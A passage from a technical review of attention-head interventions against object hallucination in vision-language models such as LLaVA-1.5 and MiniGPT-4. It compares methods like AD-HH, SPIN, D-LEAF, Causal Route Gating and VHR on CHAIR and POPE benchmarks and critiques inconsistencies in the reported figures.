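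Yang and colleagues report two different CHAIR_I figures for AD-HH on COCO. Two of their tables give 8.0%, but the appendix table that compares ways of ranking heads gives 8.8%, with the same CHAIR_S of 29.6%. They do not explain the difference. Both figures are well below the unmodified model's 13.3%.

Another group found a similarly large effect on LLaVA's captions. In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran AD-HH on LLaVA-1.5-7B as a baseline for their own method. CHAIR_S fell from 52.2% to 33.2% and CHAIR_I from 14.6% to 7.5%.

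AD-HH's advantage over the other methods is less certain. Cheng and colleagues found that OPERA lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S by 8.2 points, from 52.8% to 44.6%, compared with 1.6 points in the table above. They allowed captions of up to 512 tokens, which may account for some of the difference. The 8.2-point drop is still much smaller than AD-HH's, but it suggests that the table understates how much OPERA can reduce hallucination.

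### The smaller gain on MiniGPT-4

On COCO, AD-HH lowered MiniGPT-4's CHAIR_S from 40.6% to 35.2%, a relative reduction of 13%, compared with 43% for LLaVA. OPERA also reached 35.2%, but its CHAIR_I was higher than AD-HH's, at 12.8% compared with 11.7%. HALC's CHAIR_I was almost the same as AD-HH's, at 11.8%. On Nocaps, OPERA had a slightly lower CHAIR_S than AD-HH and the same CHAIR_I. The 1.3-fold reduction that the paper claims for MiniGPT-4 comes from a version with fine-tuned heads, while AD-HH alone achieves a 1.15-fold reduction.

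With 500 captions, the drop of 5.4 points would have a standard error of about 3 points if the captions with and without AD-HH were independent samples, so the true effect could be close to zero. Both sets describe the same photographs, so comparing them image by image might give a more precise estimate, but the paper reports no error margins. The drop of 22 points for LLaVA is about seven times its standard error.

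The gain may be smaller because hallucination in MiniGPT-4 depends less on a few heads. That would fit with fewer heads standing out in its ranking, but the Nocaps results complicate this explanation. On Nocaps, AD-HH lowered MiniGPT-4's CHAIR_S by 10.6 points, more than it lowered LLaVA's, although MiniGPT-4 started from a much higher score.

### Results on other tasks

Removing attention to text could make a model worse at tasks that require reading or general knowledge. Yang and colleagues checked for this with MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that test several abilities together, where higher scores are better.

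| | LLaVA, greedy | LLaVA, AD-HH | MiniGPT-4, greedy | MiniGPT-4, AD-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 36.3 | 38.4 | 26.5 | 28.2 |
| Reading text in images | 21.8 | 26.0 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| Knowledge | 17.0 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 16.1 |
| Language generation | 18.9 | 21.9 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Spatial awareness | 24.8 | 30.3 | 22.3 | 26.1 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| Total | 31.4 | 34.3 | 22.2 | 23.8 |

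LLaVA improved or stayed level in every category. MiniGPT-4 lost a little in knowledge and language generation, the two categories where one would most expect a loss, but gained in the others. Its total was only 0.2 points above OPERA's. Neither model showed signs of serious damage.

On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about perception and reasoning, LLaVA's total rose about 1%, from 1,791.64 to 1,812.36. Such a small change is weak evidence of improvement. When Qian and colleagues ran four MME categories three times, AD-HH raised the average score from 540.0 to 566.1, but the unmodified model's scores had a standard deviation of 39.7.

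AD-HH made almost no difference on POPE. Qian and colleagues measured 85.0% accuracy on the random split, compared with 85.1% for the unmodified model, and accuracy on the popular and adversarial splits was the same with and without AD-HH. But when they turned the POPE questions into multiple-choice questions with four objects each, AD-HH raised accuracy from 72.8% to 78.5% on the random split and by 3 to 4 points on the other two.

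The null result on POPE is not surprising, since a one-word answer leaves the heads almost no earlier output to attend to. The heads that cause errors in captions may also differ from those that cause errors in yes/no answers. Qian and colleagues scored heads by how much they favour hallucinated answers, and the rankings for two sets of yes/no questions had a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation between yes/no and multiple-choice questions about similar content was only 0.12. Answer length does not explain why AD-HH helped with multiple-choice questions, which also have short answers.

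### Why remove text instead of strengthening the image?

Yang and colleagues found that raising the weights on image tokens in the same 20 heads did not reduce hallucination. To explain this, they suggest that changing the image weights cannot cancel the text's contribution if the text vectors point in directions that no combination of image vectors can reproduce.

To test this, they collected the features of text tokens in a matrix $S_{\text{text}}$ and those of image tokens in a matrix $S_{\text{image}}$. They then projected each set onto the space spanned by the other and reported the size of the result:

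$$\left\|S_{\text{text}}(S_{\text{text}}^{\top}S_{\text{text}})^{-1}S_{\text{text}}^{\top}S_{\text{image}}\right\|_F=3636.3$$

$$\left\|S_{\text{image}}(S_{\text{image}}^{\top}S_{\text{image}})^{-1}S_{\text{image}}^{\top}S_{\text{text}}\right\|_F=15688.5$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Yang and colleagues call these numbers projection distances and interpret the larger one as evidence that image tokens cannot represent certain text directions.

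The formulas do not measure that. A projection is the part of the text features that image tokens *can* reproduce. The claim concerns the part left over, the residual, whose size follows from Pythagoras' theorem:

$$\|\text{residual}\|^2=\|S_{\text{text}}\|^2-\|\text{projection}\|^2$$

The paper does not give the total size of the text features, so we cannot calculate the residual from 15,688.5 alone. Image tokens would reproduce 96% of the squared size if the total were 16,000, which would cast doubt on the explanation, but only 27% if it were 30,000.

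The formulas may contain a misprint, and the numbers may really be the sizes of the residuals. Even then, they would be hard to compare, because the Frobenius norm also grows with the number of tokens and the length of their vectors. A larger number for text could just mean that the text vectors are longer.

It is also unclear whether the measurement applies to single heads. A head's values have only 128 dimensions, and 576 image tokens could easily span all of them, so that every text direction would lie within that span. With 128 dimensions, the matrix inverse in the second formula would also not exist if each column were one image token. The features probably come from the model's full vectors of 4,096 numbers, where 576 tokens can span only part of the space, but the intervention takes place inside the heads.

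A simpler explanation is that setting the text weights to zero removes the text part, whatever direction it points in. Multiplying the image weights by a factor $c$ instead gives an output of $c\,o_{\text{image}}+o_{\text{text}}+o_{\text{system}}$, which still contains the text part at full strength. In head A, even the largest factor tested, 3.5, would raise the image weight only from 0.13 to 0.46, still below the text's 0.62. And if the image part of a head carries little information about the object in question, strengthening it would not help much.

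Removing a head's attention to text can also remove visual information, because text tokens carry some of it alongside linguistic habits. Qian and colleagues blocked all attention from LLaVA's output tokens to the image, so that visual information could reach the answer only through the tokens of the request. Accuracy on POPE's random split fell by 1.9 points, to 83.2%, so the question's tokens had already absorbed most of the visual information needed. In captions, however, the same block raised CHAIR_I from 14.6% to 32.4%.

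This may be why the opposite intervention can also work. *AdaIAT* (2026) describes a method that increases attention to the text the model has already generated. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced hallucination about as much as PAI, which raises attention to the image, while keeping the variety of words close to that of greedy decoding. Attention to text is evidently not harmful in general, and the AD-HH results support only the narrower claim that the text contributions of 20 particular heads in LLaVA make invented objects more likely.

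## Is it better to choose the heads anew for each word?

AD-HH is limited to the same 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads for every picture and every word. This fixed list may omit a head that contributes to a particular error, or include one that is harmless in that case.

Newer methods such as SPIN, D-LEAF, VIB-Probe and Causal Route Gating therefore choose the heads again at every decoding step. All four lower CHAIR scores in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it is much less clear that choosing word by word is the reason.

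### Muting the heads that attend least to the image

SPIN uses the simplest signal. Sarkar, Che and colleagues introduced it in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression* (2025). As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the rule in *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, the program ranks the heads within each layer by their attention to the image and mutes the lowest. In its strictest form, this multiplies each head's output by a mask value of 0 or 1:

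$$o_h'=m_h\,o_h,\qquad m_h=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if head } h \text{ is among the lowest in its layer}\\1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The selection can change from word to word. A head might put 30% of its attention weight on the image at "table" and keep its output, then put 3% on the image at "fork" and have its output removed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind AD-HH) ran SPIN as a baseline for their own method, D-LEAF, with captions of up to 512 tokens. Each cell below shows CHAIR_S, then CHAIR_I, as percentages averaged over five runs.

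| | Greedy | SPIN | D-LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.1 / 13.0 | 29.0 / 8.7 | 23.4 / 6.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.0 / 10.8 | 24.6 / 9.4 | 11.6 / 4.7 |
| Shikra | 54.6 / 15.0 | 38.6 / 10.9 | 26.4 / 10.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 48.1 / 14.2 | 48.8 / 14.0 | 22.4 / 8.5 |

SPIN lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S by 18 points but did not improve InstructBLIP's. On a multi-turn version of POPE, it raised LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial split from 77.0% to 80.3% but lowered Shikra's accuracy on the random split from 80.8% to 64.7%. Muting heads can evidently make a model much less accurate if the rule for choosing them does not suit that model.

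One reason may be that the share of attention a head gives the image does not show which way the head pushes the answer. Another may be that SPIN selects heads within each layer separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues took the hallucinated words from captions of 500 COCO images and ranked the heads of all layers together by SPIN's score. The 50 lowest heads clustered in a few layers, and most layers had fewer than the average number. A method that mutes some heads in every layer will therefore mute some that are working normally. In one ambiguous photograph, SPIN left a hallucination in place, but muting the same number of heads chosen from the whole model removed it. This is only one example, and a low image share may be normal for some layers.

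### Correcting weak heads from a strong one

D-LEAF first looks for layers whose attention to the image is spread too thinly. For each image token $n$, it takes the highest weight that any head in the layer gives to that token. It treats these maxima as a probability distribution $p$ and computes the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{n}p_n\log p_n$$

In a picture with only four patches, a distribution of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If all four values are 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum. High entropy means that the layer does not single out any part of the picture.

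The program flags a layer if its entropy is higher than the lowest value in any earlier layer. Within a flagged layer, it finds the few heads with the lowest image attention share, usually three to five, and mixes in the image weights of the head with the highest share:

$$a_{h}^{\text{image}}\leftarrow\gamma\,a_{\text{best}}^{\text{image}}+(1-\gamma)\,a_{h}^{\text{image}}$$

The strength $\gamma$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9. If a weak head has an image share of 0.10, the best head has 0.60 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the weak head's image share becomes 0.50. The formula changes only the image weights, so unless the program renormalises, the other tokens keep their weight of 0.90 and the total weight rises to 1.40. The correction then adds to the image part of the output without removing the text part. The weak head still uses its own values, so the correction transfers the best head's weighting of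 the patches but not the information that head extracts from them.

D-LEAF had lower CHAIR scores than SPIN on all four models in the table. The largest relative reduction was on MiniGPT-4, where D-LEAF's CHAIR_S was 53% lower than SPIN's. The reported reduction in CHAIR_I compared with SPIN is 57%, but the paper's figures of 9.40% and 4.72% give 50%. On the multi-turn POPE questions, LLaVA's accuracy on the random split rose only from 86.6% to 87.8%. The gain on the adversarial split was larger, from 77.0% to 84.9%, though with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

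The rule for flagging layers can flag most of them, because it exempts a layer only if its entropy is lower than that of every earlier layer. If the entropies of 32 layers came in random order, about four layers would meet that condition and the program would flag the other 28. The entropies of real layers are not randomly ordered, but one sharply focused early layer would be enough for the program to flag every later layer.

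The choice of heads may also matter less than the method's design implies. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of corrected heads per layer from 5 to 25, CHAIR_S stayed below that of the unmodified model. LLaVA has 32 heads per layer, so correcting 25 changes most of them.

D-LEAF supports its two signals with a comparison of real and hallucinated words in MiniGPT-4's captions. Entropy was significantly higher at hallucinated words, and every head attended more to the image at real ones. The second finding does not seem to hold for all models. Wang and colleagues found heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that attended more to the image when the model hallucinated, and D-LEAF would not select these heads for their excess attention.

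### Following a detector's risk score

The rules behind SPIN and D-LEAF are based on the assumption that low attention to the image is the problem. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to recognise hallucinations from the outputs of all heads. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the detector receives 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers at each step, or 131,072 numbers. A small network compresses them into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers and computes a risk score $s$ from it.

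Such a large input makes it easy for a detector to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The training loss therefore has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{BCE}(y,\hat p)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z\mid\text{head outputs})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term, binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong predictions. The second keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a standard normal, which limits how much detail from the input the detector can retain. Removing the second term lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 82.4% to 71.9% on a set of detailed image descriptions.

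During captioning, the program intervenes when the risk score exceeds a threshold based on the average score in the training data. It computes the gradient $g_h$ of the score with respect to each head's output $o_h$. The product $\langle g_h,o_h\rangle$ estimates how much the head contributes to the score. The program takes the 5% of heads with the largest products, ignoring their sign, and scales their outputs:

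$$o_h'=\alpha_h\,o_h,\qquad \alpha_h=1-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\langle g_h,o_h\rangle\big)$$

The model then repeats the decoding step with the scaled outputs and generates a new token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5% of the heads is about 51. The program often alters fewer than that, because some of these heads may have negative products, in which case $\alpha_h$ is 1 and their outputs don't change.

With the published $\lambda$ of 0.001, a head with a product of 2 keeps 99.8% of its output. The product would have to be 500 to halve the output. Zhang and colleagues do not report how large the products are, so it is hard to tell whether the method suppresses heads strongly or only slightly.

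VIB-Probe lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 59.3% to 44.9% and its CHAIR_I from 18.2% to 14.1%. In the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 40.7% to 32.1%. Accuracy on POPE rose by 1.1 points in the older model and 4.1 in the newer one. PAI reached a CHAIR_S of 46.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is 1.8 points higher than VIB-Probe's, but with 500 captions that difference is well within the margin of error.

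The gradient in this method passes through the detector, not the language model. A large product shows that the detector relies on a head, but that head may not have caused the error. Some heads may only reflect a mistake that arose elsewhere, and scaling them down would lower the risk score without making the hallucinated word less likely.

The detector is also weaker on captions than on short answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUC was 0.97 on POPE but 0.75 on COCO captions. For captions, Zhang and colleagues trained it on the last token of each sentence or marked passage, but the intervention uses it at every token. By then, the hallucinated object is already in the text, so the detector may have learned to recognise errors already made better than errors about to happen.

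### Damping only the text part of a head

SPIN and VIB-Probe both scale a head's whole output, so they weaken any useful image information along with the text. Causal Route Gating avoids this. Cheng and colleagues use the exact split of a head's output into an image part and a text part, and give each part its own gate:

$$o'=g_{\text{image}}\,o_{\text{image}}+g_{\text{text}}\,o_{\text{text}}$$

Every token that is not an image token counts as text here. Both gates are normally 1. Let $\ell(g_{\text{image}},g_{\text{text}})$ be the model's decision score for given gate values. In yes/no questions this is the "yes" minus "no" score used earlier, and in captions it is the log-probability of the word the model is about to output. The effect of each part is the drop in the score when its gate closes:

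$$\Delta_{\text{image}}=\ell(1,1)-\ell(0,1),\qquad \Delta_{\text{text}}=\ell(1,1)-\ell(1,0)$$

Measuring both effects exactly for all 1,024 heads would take 2,048 extra runs per word. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate the effects by multiplying a single gradient by $o_{\text{image}}$ and $o_{\text{text}}$.

The method changes a head only if the two effects have opposite signs:

| | Text part raises the score | Text part lowers the score |
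|---|---|---|
| **Image part raises the score** | No change | Conflict A: mild damping |
| **Image part lowers the score** | Conflict B: strong damping | No change |

In Conflict B, the text part supports a word and the image part counts against it, which Cheng and colleagues regard as typical of hallucination. Conflict A is the reverse, and they attribute it to noise in the text.

Within each group, the program ranks heads by the Visual Reliance Index, the image part's portion of the total effect:

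$$\text{VRI}=\frac{|\Delta_{\text{image}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{image}}|+|\Delta_{\text{text}}|+\varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is tiny and prevents division by zero. An index near 0 means that the text part dominates. The program selects the $k$ heads with the lowest index in each group and numbers them from $i=0$ upwards. Their text gates are then

$$g_{\text{text}}=g_{\min}+(g_{\max}-g_{\min})\left(\frac{i}{k-1}\right)^{\gamma}$$

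The range from $g_{\min}$ to $g_{\max}$ is 0.5 to 1 in Conflict A and 0 to 0.5 in Conflict B.

When the model is asked "Is there a chair in the image?" about the dining table without chairs, one head's image part might have an effect of −0.3, towards "no", and its text part an effect of +0.9, towards "yes". The head is then in Conflict B, and its index is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. Together, the two parts push the score towards "yes" by 0.6.

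The program damps the head according to its rank, not directly according to its index of 0.25. For LLaVA on the adversarial split of POPE, $k$ is 9 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the head has the third-lowest index in its group, its gate is 0.5 × (2/8)^0.5 = 0.25. The text effect shrinks from 0.9 to about 0.23, and the head now pushes slightly towards "no", by about 0.08. The head would lose practically all of its text part if its index were the lowest, and none of it if its index were the tenth-lowest.

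It is unclear how many heads this affects, because the algorithm picks $k$ heads per group from all layers together, while the appendix describes picking them in each layer. On POPE's popular split, where $k$ is 11 and the method covers 12 layers, it would affect at most 22 heads according to the algorithm and up to 264 according to the appendix.

### What Causal Route Gating achieves

On COCO captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S fell from 52.8% to 34.2% and its CHAIR_I from 15.9% to 11.2%. The captions did not become shorter, and they mentioned slightly more of the objects actually present. Qwen-VL-Chat's CHAIR_S fell by a similar amount, from 50.2% to 32.4%.

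LLaVA also improved on other benchmarks. On AMBER, which covers attributes and relations as well as objects, the share of hallucinated objects in descriptions fell from 8.3% to 4.6%, and F1 on yes/no questions rose from 73.7% to 77.5%. On MMHal-Bench, 96 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, the rate of hallucinated answers fell from 65.3% to 50.9%. The total MME score rose from 1,640 to 1,897.

The POPE results look just as good, with LLaVA's average accuracy rising from 81.4% to 87.7%, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that the baseline is weak. Cheng and colleagues report F1 scores for unmodified LLaVA of 81.3% on the random split and 77.6% on the adversarial one, while the paper that introduced LLaVA-1.5 reports 87.3% and 84.2%. Compared with those higher figures, Causal Route Gating gains about two points on the random split and is slightly worse on the adversarial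 one, at 83.8%.

The second is that some of the scores are incompatible with each other. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so accuracy $A$ sets a lower limit on F1. The limit applies when the model makes no mistakes about absent objects, and all its errors are objects it fails to confirm:

$$F_1\geq 2-\frac{1}{A}$$

For LLaVA on the popular split, the paper reports an accuracy of 88.40%, which requires an F1 of at least 86.88%, but the reported F1 is 86.54%. The F1 scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the random and popular splits are also too low for the reported accuracy, so three of the nine pairs of accuracy and F1 are impossible. Either some of the figures are wrong or the questions differ from the standard set.

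Cheng and colleagues also tuned $k$ and $\gamma$ separately for each benchmark, and even for each split of POPE. Someone using the model on new questions would have to use one compromise setting.

Damping only Conflict B heads gave a CHAIR_S of 34.7%, and damping only Conflict A heads gave 35.2%, compared with 34.2% for damping both. This is the most puzzling result, because almost all of the gain remains without damping the heads that supposedly mark hallucination.

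This is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. In Conflict A, the text part counts against the word the model has chosen, so damping it should make that word more likely. Under greedy decoding, the model should then usually keep the word, hallucinated or not. The POPE results are hard to explain for the same reason. Damping Conflict A heads should push answers towards "yes" and damping Conflict B heads towards "no", yet each alone raised average accuracy by about six points, and damping both did hardly better.

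Perhaps moderately weakening text in these layers reduces hallucination, whichever heads are affected. The damped heads may also interact in ways that estimates for single heads do not predict. A random-head control could help separate these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

### Does the estimate match real removal?

Cheng and colleagues checked whether the gradient estimates the effects correctly, using 50 POPE questions. For each question, they took 32 heads, 16 with the lowest index and 16 drawn at random, closed one gate at a time, and compared the actual change in the score with the estimate.

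| | Correlation, all heads | Lowest index | Random heads | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image part | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 93.1% |
| Text part | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 90.4% |

The estimates were most accurate for the heads that the method is most likely to select. Both signs were correct in 86.7% of cases. In the rest, the method could misclassify agreement as conflict or damp a head by the wrong amount.

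This is good evidence for the estimates in yes/no questions, where the model makes a single decision. The test does not cover captions. It also closes one gate at a time, while the method changes many at once, and heads can compensate for each other. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that damping few heads, and only partly, keeps such interactions small.

### Is it harmful to cut heads off abruptly?

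Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, object to methods such as SPIN that mute heads completely. They argue that setting some heads' outputs to zero causes a sudden break in the model's internal features, because the heads in a layer work together and later layers receive the sum of their outputs. They add that muting heads discards any useful context and knowledge of language those heads contributed, which can make the text less fluent and less detailed.

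The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect has to be measured. The best evidence comes from AD-HH, where removing all text attention from the 20 heads at every step lowered BLEU by at most about one point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also found that muting the heads with low attention to the image had a drawback, because it shortened LLaVA's captions.

Xu and colleagues propose a continuous correction, SADI, that makes no decision about which heads to mute. For each image token $n$, it takes the median $C_n$ of the absolute attention scores across the heads in a layer, and their standard deviation $S_n$. It then raises each head's score before the softmax:

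$$s_{h,n}'=s_{h,n}+\alpha_n\,C_n\,M_{h,n},\qquad M_{h,n}=\min\left(1,\frac{\big||s_{h,n}|-C_n\big|}{S_n}\right)$$

A head close to the median hardly changes, while one that deviates by a standard deviation or more is corrected in full. The strength $\alpha_n$ is greater for parts of the picture where the heads differ more. Xu and colleagues report that this correction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 53.0% to 20.4% and its CHAIR_I from 15.6% to 4.9%.

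Using absolute scores is questionable, for much the same reason as in PAI. If most heads give one patch a score of −5 and another a score of 1, the first has the higher median absolute score. The correction can therefore be up to five times as large for the patch that most heads ignore. SADI also combines gradual correction with a general increase in attention to the image, so its low CHAIR scores do not show that other methods were limited by abrupt correction.

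Causal Route Gating answers the objection differently, by leaving the image part alone and reducing the text part by degrees. A damped head therefore usually keeps some of its contribution from the text. The change is smaller than muting the whole head, but it is not entirely smooth. In Conflict B, the last selected head has a gate of about 0.5 and the next in the ranking has a gate of 1. A tiny change in an effect close to zero can also turn agreement into conflict from one word to the next. None of these papers compares abrupt and gradual damping of the same heads by the same method.

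### Per-word choice against a fixed set

So far, choosing heads for each word has not been shown to beat a fixed set. The main comparisons in the D-LEAF, VIB-Probe and Causal Route Gating papers leave out AD-HH, so these methods can be compared with it only by using results from different experiments. The table gives CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Choice of heads | Unmodified | With method | Relative reduction |
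|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-HH, original paper | Fixed | 51.8% | 29.6% | 43% |
| AD-HH, run by Qian and colleagues | Fixed | 52.2% | 33.2% | 36% |
| SPIN, run by Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Per word | 47.1% | 29.0% | 38% |
| D-LEAF | Per word | 47.1% | 23.4% | 50% |
| VIB-Probe | Per word | 59.3% | 44.9% | 24% |
| Causal Route Gating | Per word | 52.8% | 34.2% | 35% |

Only D-LEAF reports a larger relative reduction in hallucination than the original AD-HH paper. The settings differ too much to draw conclusions from the gap. For example, the original AD-HH experiments limited captions to 128 tokens, while D-LEAF's allowed 512. D-LEAF also adds attention to the image, whereas AD-HH removes attention to text, so a difference in their results could come from how they change attention rather than from which heads they choose.

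The closest direct comparison is with ICT, which adds shift vectors to selected heads. Cheng and colleagues report an average accuracy over the three POPE splits of 87.7% for Causal Route Gating and 87.4% for ICT. ICT has the higher F1, at 87.1% compared with 86.6%. The two methods also use different operations.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues measured a CHAIR_S of 34.2% when they applied Causal Route Gating at every decoding step and 45.3% when they limited it to the first token. They conclude that later steps matter because many hallucinated objects appear well after the first word. If the limited version kept its first set of gates for the whole caption, this would be evidence for choosing heads again at each word, but the paper does not make clear whether it did so or left the rest of the caption unmodified. The test conditions are also uncertain, because the paper gives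 a limit of 128 tokens for this test but repeats the exact scores from its main experiment, where the limit was 512.

Cheng and colleagues also tried intervening only when the next word was one of the objects that CHAIR checks. This gave a CHAIR_S of 33.4%, slightly better than intervening at every step, so most of the benefit seems to come from a few words. AD-HH can already make some use of this through its threshold.

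There is still a reasonable case for choosing heads for each word. Wang and colleagues found that most of the departure from normal attention occurred outside the most affected 10% of heads. A fixed list of 20 heads would miss much of it, although not every departure causes an error. Researchers could test whether this matters by applying AD-HH's own operation to 20 heads per step in two runs, with the same photographs and caption limit. One run would use heads chosen once from training images, and the other would choose them anew for each word.

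## Can selected heads be strengthened or steered toward the image?

Most of the methods described so far reduce how much certain heads take from the text. Others find heads that use the image and strengthen their influence. Yang and colleagues saw no benefit from raising the image weights in LLaVA's hallucination heads, but the methods below choose different heads.

Doubling the outputs of image-sensitive heads lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S by about a third. Adding a fixed vector to selected heads, as ICT does, is associated with higher scores, but much of ICT's reported gain on POPE may come from an unequal comparison.

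### Doubling the output of image-sensitive heads

He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, measure how much a head uses the image by taking the image away. The model performs the same decoding step with and without the picture, and the head's score is the distance between its two outputs:

$$\text{VHD}_{l,i}=\left\|A_{l,i}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_V,x_T)-A_{l,i}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_T)\right\|_2$$

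Here $A_{l,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $l$, $x_V$ is the image, $x_T$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.1) with the image and (0.5, 0.4) without it. The difference is (0.3, −0.3), and its length, the head's VHD, is 0.42.

VHD can detect heads that the image attention share misses. A head that attends only to text can still have a high VHD, because the vectors of the text tokens also change when the image is removed. But VHD ignores the direction of the change, so it does not show whether the head helps the model name the right objects. Part of the change is also unrelated to visual content, because without image tokens the head must put all its attention weight on the text.

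Just before LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the first word of a caption, a few heads had much higher scores than the others. He et al. then summed the highest scores in each layer at each word in the captions of 500 images. The sum tended to be lower at hallucinated words than at correct ones, which fits the idea that the model produces hallucinated words mostly from learned language patterns.

Vision-aware Head Reinforcement (VHR), the method built on this score, selects heads at the first decoding step. In each layer it covers, VHR first excludes heads that become unusually active when the image is removed, because amplifying them would probably strengthen the wrong signal despite their high VHD. It excludes a head if both its VHD and the squared length of its output without the image are more than one standard deviation above the layer's average. It then doubles the outputs of the half of the heads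 with the highest VHD.

VHR changes 240 of LLaVA's 1,024 heads, all in the second layer and the last 14. It chooses them anew for each image, going through the layers in order, so each layer's scores reflect the changes already made to earlier layers. It then keeps the same heads for the rest of the caption, because the model reuses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, and changing the selection midway would mix values from differently modified versions of the model.

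He and colleagues also prove that multiplying one head's output by more than 1 turns the layer's combined vector towards that head's contribution. The proof applies to any head, including a hallucination head, so the case for VHR still depends on choosing the right heads.

### What amplification achieves

The table gives CHAIR_S followed by CHAIR_I, as percentages averaged over five samples of 500 COCO images. LLaVA-NeXT is a later version of LLaVA that takes higher-resolution images.

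| | Greedy | VHR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.7 / 14.3 | 33.3 / 9.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 45.3 / 13.0 | 37.8 / 9.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 29.1 / 8.1 | 25.0 / 6.8 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the best of the other methods compared reached a CHAIR_S of 38.8%. With VHR, captions stayed about the same length in both LLaVA models and grew longer in InstructBLIP. On POPE, however, VHR raised F1 by at most half a point in any of the three models. He et al. suggest that a method aimed at language habits has little to correct in yes/no answers.

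Varying the strength gives some evidence that the selected heads matter. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, where a factor of 1 means no change:

| Factor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S | 63.3% | 55.8% | 49.7% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 3.6% |
| Words per caption | 86 | 84 | 83 | 81 | 88 | 145 |

Hallucination rises steadily as the heads get weaker and falls as they get stronger. The last column suggests that a low CHAIR score can be misleading. A model that names almost no false objects in 145 words is more likely to be failing to write usable descriptions than to have stopped hallucinating, and He and colleagues attribute the figure to disrupted behaviour.

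In another experiment, they chose the heads from a single example and amplified those same heads for every picture. With the same operation, CHAIR_S fell only to 44.7% in LLaVA-1.5, did not improve in InstructBLIP, and rose from 29.1% to 37.0% in LLaVA-NeXT. This is close to a random-head control, and it shows that amplifying any half of the heads is not enough.

The experiment by He and colleagues indicates that heads chosen using one picture are a poor choice for others. They conclude more broadly that the heads have to be chosen separately for each picture, but they did not test a fixed list based on hundreds of pictures, like the one AD-HH uses, which might do better.

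The choice of layers also matters. Amplifying heads only in the second layer gave a CHAIR_S of 40.8%, and amplifying heads only in the last 14 layers gave 42.0%, so neither group of heads accounts for the whole effect. The second layer is a less dependable target, since He and colleagues report that including it helped little or even caused instability on some harder benchmarks.

### Image tokens that attract attention but carry little information

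*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to attention weights to find useful heads, but corrects for image tokens that, it argues, draw a lot of attention without carrying any information about the picture. A head that attends to these tokens has a high image attention share but may be of little use.

Chen, Li and colleagues use the logit lens to find what they call inert tokens. The logit lens takes a token's vector at an intermediate layer and looks up the word that the model's output layer would assign to it. For a patch that shows a phone, the early layers give meaningless words, but after layer 20 the word is "phone". Inert tokens give the same meaningless word, such as "kwiet", in layer after layer.

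The first step is to list suspicious words. A word scores highly if it dominates the word sequences of many tokens and those tokens receive a lot of attention. An image token counts as inert if listed words make up a large enough share of its sequence. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, only about 1% of image tokens are inert, but three-quarters of these are among the 5% that receive the most attention. Most lie in the background.

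The score for a head is its image attention share without the inert tokens:

$$\text{NHAR}_h=\sum_{\substack{j\,\in\,\text{image}\\ j\,\notin\,\text{inert}}}a_j$$

Suppose one head puts 50% of its weight on the image, but 40 of those points fall on inert tokens, so its score is 0.10. A head that puts 30% of its weight on the image, none of it on inert tokens, scores 0.30 and ranks higher.

Chen, Li and colleagues average this score over the correct object words in captions of 500 images and select the top 450 heads, which is 44% of the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their method, HAVAE, then raises the selected heads' weights on the image at every decoding step:

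$$a_{h,j}\leftarrow a_{h,j}+\alpha\,\bar a_j$$

Here $\bar a_j$ is the average weight that all heads in the layer give to image token $j$, and $\alpha$ is 0.6 for LLaVA's captions. If a head's image weights add up to 0.60 and the average total across the layer's heads is 0.30, the new total is 0.78. The formula applies to every image token, so it also raises attention to the inert ones.

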